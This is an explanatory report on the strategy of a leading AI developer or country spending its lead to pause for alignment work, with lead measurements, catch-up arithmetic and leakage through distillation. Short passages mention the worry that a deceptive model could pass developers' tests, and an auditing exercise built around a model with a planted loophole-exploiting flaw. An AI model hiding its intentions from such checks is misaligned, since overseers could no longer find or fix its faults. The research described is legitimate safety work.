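# Using a Lead in Frontier AI to Buy Time for Alignment Work

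## What the strategy is and what it assumes

Spending a lead is a proposed strategy for building very capable artificial intelligence without losing control of it. A company, or a group of allied states, gets ahead of its rivals in AI. At a chosen point, it slows or pauses work on making its systems more capable, uses the time for safety work, and then continues while it is still ahead. The lead is its distance from a specific rival, usually measured in months. Some writers call the strategy "burning" a lead.

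The companies in question are frontier developers, the handful (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The safety work is mostly alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It is not obvious why a rich company could not do this work while building its systems, or why a few months should matter much.

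### Why alignment takes time, and why there may be little of it

Developers choose a modern AI system's design, data and training procedure, but they don't write its behaviour line by line. Training produces billions of numbers that determine the behaviour in ways developers don't fully understand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact shape. He worries that developers cannot check such a system for bad intentions as they would check ordinary code. They can question it and watch what it does, but a system that had learned to deceive might well pass these tests.

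Alignment research tries to get round this. Some of it tries to set the rewards in training so that a system seldom does well by cheating or manipulating its supervisors. Other work looks for faults after training, relying on interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model represent. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools. He was prepared to bet that such methods would reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems by 2027. But he also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so it might come before the methods are reliable. A slowdown would be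 one way to close that gap.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave more reasons for delay in an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). He said the worst failures may stay hidden until it is too late to fix them, so developers can't rely on the trial and error that lets most engineering move fast. On the way to superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, they will probably have to halt several times and occasionally redo a training run with a different design. Safety measures may also use computing power, which would make training take longer. Kokotajlo expects the whole job to take more than a year, and thinks even a decade would probably be too short if humans did all the research. Part of his case is that most hard things take longer than three months, which is weak evidence about this particular task. His point about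 hidden failures is stronger and does not depend on his time estimates.

Slow work is urgent because AI research may be automated, meaning that AI systems would do most of the work of building better AI systems. Once AI can replace human researchers, a developer can run as many AI researchers as its computers allow. They build better models, which then do better research and build better models still. If this loop ran quickly enough, it would cause an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast growth in capability. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, drew on an analysis by the researcher Tom Davidson to suggest that "mere months" might separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI. He added that a loop that mostly multiplies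 the number of human-level AIs would be easier to keep aligned than one that mostly raises the ability of each.

Automation would speed up safety research too, which is why a lead of a few months can look so valuable. A month of alignment work by thousands of AIs working without rest could be worth far more than a month of human effort today. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026) that even if AIs do all the alignment work, it still matters how much time they have to do it.

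Many people reject this picture. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), found the AI Futures Project's latest scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin. Someone who agrees with Lee has no reason to use a lead for alignment work, because the argument for doing so assumes that losing control of AI is a real possibility.

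### Spending a lead and dropping out

Carlsmith distinguishes two things a developer can do on its own. It can burn a lead, which means slowing down while it is far enough ahead that it does not fall behind. Or it can drop out of the race, which means slowing or stopping even though rivals will overtake it.

Spending a lead and dropping out of the race can look identical from inside the company. Suppose a developer halts all capability work for three months while its nearest rival, five months behind, keeps to its usual pace. When the halt ends, the rival is still two months short of the level at which the leader stopped, so the leader has spent three months of its five-month lead. If the rival had started one month behind, it would have drawn level after the first month and been two months ahead by the end, and the developer would have dropped out. The developer has the same staff doing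 the same safety research in both cases. Only the rival's position differs, and the developer may know that only roughly, so a company could set out to spend a lead and find out afterwards that it had none.

Carlsmith lists several reasons a developer might choose to drop out. The risks of continuing may be too high, or the developer may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else is going to. It might also hope to ease the pressure on everyone else a little. After dropping out, it can still publish safety research and devote more of its resources to it, but it loses its place at the frontier and the chance to decide how the most capable systems get built.

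In an agreed pause, several developers or countries slow down together, each with some assurance that the others are doing the same. This doesn't require anyone to have a lead. The most detailed current proposal is Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the companion Plan C, a leader uses part of its lead for safety work without an international deal. Plan D is a race, in which developers keep going regardless of the size of the lead and do whatever safety work they can fit in. Even a well-intentioned company with a six-month lead is racing if it never slows down.

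### The argument in five premises

The case for spending a lead depends on five claims.

1. **A careful actor can get ahead.** It is not enough that somebody leads. The leader has to be a developer or a coalition that would use the margin for safety.
2. **The lead lasts while it slows.** Rivals keep working during the slowdown. They may also copy the leader's methods, steal its models or take the pause as their chance to catch up.
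3. **The actor chooses to slow.** Having the margin does not oblige anyone to use it, and the leader will be under commercial or military pressure to press on.
4. **The time bought lowers the risk enough.** The months have to produce systems that are safer by a margin worth the delay, and the leader has to be able to tell that they are safer.
5. **When the lead is gone, rivals do not recreate the danger.** Otherwise the leader builds its own system with care, and a less careful developer builds an equally capable one half a year later.

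The strategy needs all five premises to hold, which is less likely than it seems when each is judged separately. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about 17 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, and the calculation slightly undervalues the plan because premises 2 and 4 can hold in part. A lead that shrinks faster than expected still provides some weeks, and safety research that falls short of its goal may still make a catastrophe less likely. Premises 3 and 5 leave less room for partial success. A leader that never slows down gains no time for safety work. If a careless rival arrives soon afterwards with a dangerous system, the leader's caution has mainly changed who causes the disaster and when, unless the leader can stop the rival, defend against its system or give it a safety method it will actually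 use.

Premises 1 and 3 are also in some tension. A company wins a race by moving fast, and Karnofsky's *Playbook* points out that until AI systems are actually dangerous, there is nearly always an argument for hurrying now to stay relevant and do good later. A leader that has followed this argument for years will have to notice when it no longer holds.

### Why the plan appeals

The plan has many conditions, but it is attractive because it needs only one willing actor and no treaty. As Carlsmith puts it, "a single cautious actor can just do it." He also thinks it has the advantage of putting less pressure on the world to centralise power over AI, since that pressure comes mostly from the need to make everyone comply.

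The alternatives look harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argues that any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that being months behind could mean being behind for good, so each side would have a strong incentive to break out of the treaty. According to Rodriguez and Cox, even the people who drafted Plan A put the chance of it or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent.

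But the low odds of a treaty do not make the alternatives more likely to succeed. A leader that acts alone has only as much time as its lead gives it. Carlsmith notes that the plan can also defeat itself, because if everyone races, including those who mean to use their lead for safety, nobody may end up with much of a lead.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) set out the reasoning before the companies' present rivalry, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper about whether AI developers should publish their work. He argued that openness would bring competitors closer together and so remove the option of pausing. He imagined that a method for controlling an advanced AI took six months to design, install and test, and that this work could begin only once the rest of the system was finished. In a close race, a team that took the six months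 might lose the lead to a less careful one. The more teams there are, the more likely it is that one will be willing to go ahead without safeguards. The argument depends on the assumption about timing, because developers who could finish the safety work in advance would not need a lead to make time for it.

Bostrom also addressed what would later become the fifth premise. He suggested that a frontrunner far enough ahead could accept slower but safer AI for a while, and might use that time to build enough global coordination to prevent anyone from ever launching the more dangerous kind.

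Over the next few years the idea became advice for a company. OpenAI's 2018 Charter covered the follower's role, promising to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, considered the leader's role. He imagined a company, Magma, on the verge of developing AI that could transform the world, with six months to two years before anyone else was likely to deploy similar AI, and asked what it should do with the time. His 2023 *Playbook* held that a several-month lead could allow huge amounts of automated alignment research. In it, Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and admitted he knew of no failsafe way to judge whether a company's leaders deserved such trust. Josh Clymer's *Planning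 for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) set out a plan for the same imaginary Magma.

Aschenbrenner argued that an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead over China could use part of that lead for safety, for instance by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. He thought this might be possible with a two-year lead, but that a two-month lead would leave no margin. Amodei made a similar proposal the next year. He hoped that chip export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use some of it to get interpretability to work. If both sides reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected any slowdown to be essentially impossible. Anthropic has since argued, in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, that democracies must stay ahead.

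The strategy requires different things of a company than of a state. A company has to worry about its nearest rival anywhere, which may well be in the same city. A country can be two years ahead of its adversary while its own companies are weeks apart, in which case no single company can use the national lead. The government would have to hold all of them back at once, which would require regulation or something stronger, but not a treaty. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules of this kind than about international ones, though still fairly pessimistic about both.

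By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies were asking for that kind of help. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Pacing means holding the growth of capability to a rate that safety work can match. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to adapt, and that Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called for a coordinated slowdown as a matter of survival. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who increasingly believed they could not safely slow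 the race on their own, whereas the company version of the plan requires at least one company to be able to do so.

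## What counts as a lead and how large today's leads are

Whether a company or a country can slow down without being overtaken depends on how far ahead it is. People who call one developer the leader may mean any of four things, and a developer can be far ahead in one sense and barely ahead in another.

### Four measures of a lead

A lead is usually measured in time. An analyst takes the rival's best model, finds the first date on which the leader had one at least as good, and counts the months since then. Months are the right unit for a leader that wants to know how long it can wait, but they don't show how much more the leader's model can do.

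A lead can be measured as the distance between two models on a benchmark scale. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combines several of them into one scale on which every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. In its May 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about twelve times the odds. But points don't convert into months at a fixed rate. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, almost level with the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already seven months old.

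A third measure is each side's share of the world's computing power, or compute, which Anthropic considers the most important ingredient in frontier models. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. No single developer has close to the American share. The group estimated that Google, which probably has the most chips, had about 15 per cent of the world total, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In the group's scenario, the leading American company holds 15 to 20 per cent of the world's compute and China pools 10 per cent in one national project, so the company has at most twice the compute of its Chinese rival, even though the United States had five times China's share of chips in 2024.

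The last measure is speed, because a developer that is behind may be catching up. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could complete, but that this length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

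Such rates are a poor guide to the future. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking gap on one popular index to reach zero on that date, but also found that the average gap over 18 benchmarks was not shrinking. On the projected date, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a related index and found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

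### Today's public lead and the lead that matters

A developer planning to use a lead needs to still have it when it slows down, which may be years away, and the lead could change a lot before then. The AI Futures Project thinks that enforcement of export controls on chips could decide whether the United States has a slight lead in 2027 that dwindles to almost nothing by 2030, or a strong one that lasts beyond 2035. Automated research would also change how much progress a month of lead represents. If progress becomes several times faster, a rival still three months behind could have a far less capable system.

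In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) treats the lead as a limit on delay at every capability milestone. The leader can reach each milestone later than it would at full speed, but by no more than the length of its lead, because a rival could overtake it at any of them. This is stricter than requiring only that the leader be ahead at the end, and more realistic, since a leader overtaken halfway may never get to the end.

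Nearly all published measurements compare released models, but the time a leader can use depends on the gap between its best internal system and its rival's. If the leader keeps a model internal for four months before release and the rival does so for one, a public gap of four months means an internal gap of seven. If the rival holds its models back longer than the leader does, the internal gap is smaller than the public one.

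In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to trusted defenders of critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anyone who judged Anthropic by the models on general sale that month would have underestimated the company.

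### How long a lead lasts

The size of a lead doesn't settle how long the leader can slow down, because that also depends on how fast the rival moves. Let G be the gap, measured in months of the leader's full-speed progress. Let v be the rival's speed and u the leader's reduced speed, both as fractions of the leader's full speed. Each month the rival covers v and the leader covers u, so the gap closes by v − u, and the rival draws level after

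**catch-up time = G / (v − u)**

months. If the leader's reduced speed is at least as great as the rival's, the rival never draws level.

Suppose a leader is six months of its own full-speed progress ahead of a rival that moves at half that speed. If the leader stops, the rival needs 6 / 0.5 = 12 months to catch up. If the leader continues at quarter speed, the rival needs 6 / (0.5 − 0.25) = 24 months. Slowing down therefore keeps the leader ahead for twice as long as stopping, but in both cases the rival takes 12 months to reach the level the leader had when it stopped or slowed. If that level is dangerous when a careless developer has it, the extra 12 months of lead do not postpone the danger.

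The answer is very sensitive to the rival's speed. These are the catch-up times for the same six-month gap:

| Rival's speed | Leader stops | Leader continues at quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 18 months | 72 months |
| One half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Two thirds | 9 months | about 14 months |
| Full speed | 6 months | 8 months |

The 72-month figure is too uncertain to plan around because it comes from dividing by the small difference between two speeds that nobody knows well.

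Estimating v from a rival's past progress probably gives a number that is too high. A rival that has stayed about four months behind for a year or two has been moving as fast as the leader, which would make v equal to 1. But part of that speed may come from the leader, because rivals read its papers, copy its methods and train their own models on its models' outputs (distillation). When the leader stops, rivals have nothing new to learn from it, so they slow down. The formula treats v as fixed, but v probably falls during the slowdown, perhaps only after the rival has worked through what the leader had already released.

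Other omissions have opposing effects. A rival that starts automating its own research will speed up, so v could rise again just as the gap is closing. The leader may resume faster than before, because its stock of chips can grow during a pause. In Gan's model, where compute doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late can repeat the original full-speed path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. The rival's stock of chips may be growing too. A rival may also respond to a slowdown by speeding up or by slowing down itself, which no constant can represent.

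### The gaps in 2026

The top American companies are very close together. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models released by the end of April 2026, OpenAI's best scored about 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost entirely. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows similarly small gaps on a different scale, with OpenAI at 60 and Google and Anthropic both at 57.

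Epoch AI's scores and release dates give a rough measure of leads in months. OpenAI had passed the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 six weeks before that model's release on 16 April. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April, was about two months behind the first American models to reach its level. The top score also moved from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February and to OpenAI again in March, though the margins were small enough that some of these changes may be noise. Such frequent changes make a lead hard to plan around. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on the index that Raschka used.

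China is further back. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. In the May analysis, which used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro came out about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

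The comparison between closed and open-weight models matters because no regulator can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index, up from three months in its October 2025 analysis.

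The most recent figures are Raschka's. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well or better. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The open-weight gap and the Chinese gap therefore overlap but are not the same. Kimi's 93 days also measures China's lag, which would be shorter if a Chinese company had a better closed model.

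### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement between the three-month and eight-month estimates comes from the choice of test. Developers tune their models to well-known public benchmarks, and open-weight developers seem to do it more. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on a set that CAISI had fixed in advance and that included private tests. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro scored 44. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, they scored 96 and 90. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found open models further behind on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

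The size of a lead also depends on the skill being measured. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in hacking ability than Epoch AI's general index had shown in the spring. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put the cyber gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for earlier models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI 2026), although Raschka put it only 95 days behind at launch on a general index. A leader worried about a particular dangerous ability should look at the gap in that ability.

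Some of the difference between estimates comes from how the lead is calculated. Epoch AI's four months becomes six if the open-weight model must score higher outright, rather than close enough to be statistically hard to tell apart. The date of measurement also matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. The gap grows by a day every day and drops when a better one is released, so measuring on release days gives smaller numbers than averaging over all days.

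The choice of rival model can also affect the measured lead. CAISI based its eight-month estimate on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Artificial Analysis scored two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, slightly higher at the time.

The private tests are the better guide for this strategy, because a model that does well only on familiar questions will not be much use for building its successor. This favours the higher estimates of China's lag, around six to eight months in the first half of 2026. Raschka's December figure is more recent, but it comes from a general index that may understate the lag, so it is not enough to conclude that the gap has halved.

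### If the United States stopped

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written shortly after the employees' statement on pacing, put America's raw lead over China at 4 to 8 months. But it estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. By the formula, closing that gap in a year means China would move at between one third and two thirds of America's full speed.

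The same group's earlier scenario had China 3 to 6 months behind through 2028. That figure measures how far China trails while both countries keep advancing, whereas the one-year figure measures how long one country would take to catch up if the other stopped. The two therefore conflict less than they seem to, but they aren't interchangeable. If the gap at the critical moment were 3 to 6 months and China then moved at half speed, the United States would have 6 to 12 months, with a year as the best case.

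The one-year figure is also a judgement. The group gave reasons for it but no calculation, and there is some evidence against it. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it cut most of the world off from that model's outputs. Five months later, according to Fasano and colleagues, the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. This is an imperfect test, because OpenAI was selling access to GPT-5.5 for nearly all of that time, and Zhipu could also learn from that model. UK AISI counted GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Nobody has observed a real halt, which would remove every American source of new ideas. Still, this rough guess is becoming an input to other people's models. Gan already uses a year as the limit on delay in his main scenario.

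### Which rival sets the limit

For an American company acting alone, the rival that matters is another American company. Suppose the leader is six weeks ahead and its nearest competitor can continue at full speed, which is a reasonable assumption for a company with its own frontier models and plenty of chips. The competitor would catch up in six weeks if the leader stopped, or in eight weeks if the leader continued at quarter speed. China's slower pace doesn't give the leader more time, because the domestic competitor would overtake it long before China caught up.

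The United States as a whole has a longer lead, measured against China. The estimates above suggest it would last perhaps six months to a year if US development halted completely. The government can use this lead only by holding back all the leading companies at once.

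## Getting a lead and keeping it through a slowdown

A developer that wants a lead for later usually has to go fast now, and going fast may use up the time it hopes to gain. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2023) described both the plan and this objection. He imagined careful developers who are two years ahead. If they use the lead to slow down at once, alignment researchers get two more years to study chatbots. If they wait until just before dangerous systems appear, researchers get two years to study models that resemble the dangerous ones, and probably learn more. On this argument, they should keep going at full speed until that point.

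Alexander replied that this works only if racing now produces a lead, if late months are worth much more than early ones, and if everyone later does what they promised. The record up to 2023 gave little sign of a lasting lead. DeepMind had thought it was ahead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, but within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. All this work, he wrote, had "just moved everyone forward together". In about a year, the expected date for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from around 2043 to 2031. That left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, although Alexander suspected that the forecast had moved too far.

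Suppose, using invented numbers, that one more serious competitor makes the whole field 25 per cent faster. A danger four years away then arrives in 3.2 years, and everyone loses nearly ten months. If the competitor is careful and ends up with a four-month lead, the field has given up about 2.4 months of earlier research for each month of lead. This could still be a good exchange if thousands of automated researchers work through those four months, but if the lead never appears, the ten months are lost with no benefit from a lead.

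### Being at the frontier and being ahead

The usual reply is that a careful company at the frontier can do things nobody else can. It can study the strongest models before outsiders see them, it has the computing power for large safety experiments, and governments listen to it when they write rules. In a 2025 interview, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, described several kinds of impact that only frontier companies can have, and Wiblin reports his view that Anthropic is managing to race and put safety first at the same time. According to Fortune (2026), the theory behind this position is that no rival will act as responsibly, so the careful company has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely.

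Alexander has become more favourable to the plan. In *Against SURA*, which opposes a policy he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", Alexander (2026) treats the plan as a backup in case efforts to get a global pause fail, and says it would go better with safety-minded companies as far ahead as possible. This isn't quite a reversal, because in 2023 he was asking whether anyone should speed up a race, and he now asks what to do if the race continues anyway. He also allows for a joint lead, in which several safety-minded companies pause together for as long as they are all ahead of the nearest developer that won't join. This would help an American company whose closest competitor is six weeks behind, if that competitor agreed to pause too.

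The evidence for the objection is mostly about competitive pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model.

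These accounts show that competition affects careful companies too, but not how much sooner danger will arrive because any one of them entered the race. A product that comes out three months early doesn't necessarily bring superintelligence three months closer. The effect of a single company also shrinks as the field grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were far from the frontier, but with so many of them, it is hard to believe the race would end if one careful company left.

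The reply has a different weakness. It may justify keeping up with rivals, but the plan needs a company that is well ahead, and the top American companies are weeks apart. A company level with three rivals gets nearly all the benefits the reply cites, which are strong models to study, plenty of chips and the attention of policymakers in Washington, but it has no spare time. The argument is also convenient for the people who make it. In the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, admits that he once believed what he needed to believe so that he could continue the research he loved.

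On present evidence, a careful company can reach the frontier, but attempts to pull ahead of it have mostly produced more competitors. The case for using a lead this way is stronger for a country, since the United States leads China by several months.

### How a lead leaks

A rival can narrow a lead without much effort from its own researchers, because some of what the leader knows gets out. The best-documented way this happens is distillation, which means training a model on the leader's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). By October, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, had collected reports of at least 44.8 million exchanges by four companies,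 including 28.8 million by Alibaba in just over six weeks (*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*).

OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies, described distillation as the core of their development strategy, and said that it significantly shortened their development times.

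The counts come from companies with a stake in the issue, and nobody outside has verified them. They are also weak evidence of how much China's progress depends on distillation. SCSP shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies say the campaigns had been running since at least late 2024, so the gap tripled while distillation was going on. DeepSeek, which had come closest, accounted for only about 150,000 of the reported exchanges with Claude, although it may have used other companies' models more. Distillation probably helps a good deal, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of good Chinese engineering.

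A slowdown should limit this leak, since rivals would have no new models to copy. Rivals use new releases quickly. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. The leader can also withdraw its best model, though it would lose revenue while already holding back products. Even then, some of the model's outputs will remain in circulation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that direct attacks may be fairly easy to stop, but preventing rivals from buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder.

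A slowdown erodes the leader's advantage in computing power, because rivals keep acquiring chips while the leader waits. China's own output is small. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper setting out two scenarios for US-China AI competition, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. But Chinese companies also gain access to American chips. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the export rules cover chip sales but not remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close that gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

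It is harder to measure how much published research helps rivals. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need a year to catch up after an American halt rests partly on the belief that China relies on algorithms Americans discovered. A leader that slowed down might publish more, since safety research does the most good when everyone can use it. Some of that research would help rivals build better products, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The leader would have to decide which results to share without always knowing which ones mattered for capability.

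Staff who leave also take knowledge with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI on equal terms, and Coxon split three years of research between the two. A long pause could lead researchers who want to build the next model to do so elsewhere. Losing safety staff causes a different problem. Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. That move doesn't give a rival a better model, but it leaves Anthropic with one less person inclined to slow down.

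Theft of a model's weights would be the worst leak, because the thief gets the finished system at once. It is also the only one of these leaks that could give others a model the leader has never released, which a pausing leader is likely to have. The longer the leader holds that model back for safety work, the longer thieves have to steal it. So far theft seems to have mattered less than the other leaks. When Anthropic explained how Chinese developers had stayed close, it listed smuggled chips, foreign data centres, distillation and the use of American models as research tools, but not stolen weights. Thefts may have gone undetected, though, so a company planning to rely on a secret lead can't safely assume that nobody has managed one.

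### What automated research does to a lead

Automated AI research can turn a few months' lead into a huge gap in capability, but a rival that also automates its research can close that gap in a few months. Suppose that AI systems make the leader's research ten times faster, and that its rival automates its own research three months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. If it stops there, the rival appears to be two and a half years behind. But the rival now also moves ten times as fast, so it catches up in three months, and the leader's pause can last only that long.

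The pause would be much longer if the rival could not automate its research, because it would need the full 30 months at the old pace. It might lack the chips to run enough automated researchers, for example, or its models might be slightly too weak to do the work. But a rival with more chips than the leader had at that stage could move faster than the leader did. At twenty times the old pace, it would catch up in six weeks. A rival that stole the leader's automated researcher would not have to spend three months building its own.

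A leader should therefore care more about when the rival will automate its research than about how far behind the rival looks. The large capability gap still helps, because during those three months the leader's AIs can do safety work well beyond what the rival's could do, and they may help defend against whatever the rival builds. But the gap doesn't lengthen the pause unless something holds the rival back.

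### RAND's model of lasting leads

Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled when an early lead in AI grows and when it fades. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and it tracks the gaps between them in AI technology, in how widely each economy uses AI, and in hardware. The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages push the gaps open. These advantages then fade, and from there on the gaps change mainly through their effects on one another. The technology gap follows this rule:

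**yearly change in technology gap = λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap**

The model measures gaps in logarithms. If λ is negative, knowledge spreads to the follower and the technology gap tends to close, halving in about five years when λ is −0.14. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, and the gap tends to widen. At 0.5, the highest value Sytsma allows, the gap would double in about 17 months even without the effect of deployment. The β term represents learning by doing, in which a bloc that uses AI more widely gets data and experience that improve its technology.

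The other gaps also feed back. Better technology encourages wider use, a shortage of chips limits it, and higher income pays for more chips. A lead can grow even when λ is negative, as long as these feedback loops outweigh the gaps' tendency to close.

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. In 20 to 24 per cent of them, the follower was on course to catch up, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start made the eventual gap larger when the blocs did move apart. About half of all runs ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's, in these proportions:

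| Head start | 100-fold income gap when investment adjusts quickly | 100-fold income gap when investment adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In 96 per cent of the runs with a 100-fold gap, λ was positive, so AI progress was reinforcing itself. Those runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. In nearly all the rest, the gap came from a slower loop in which the leader used its higher income to buy more chips.

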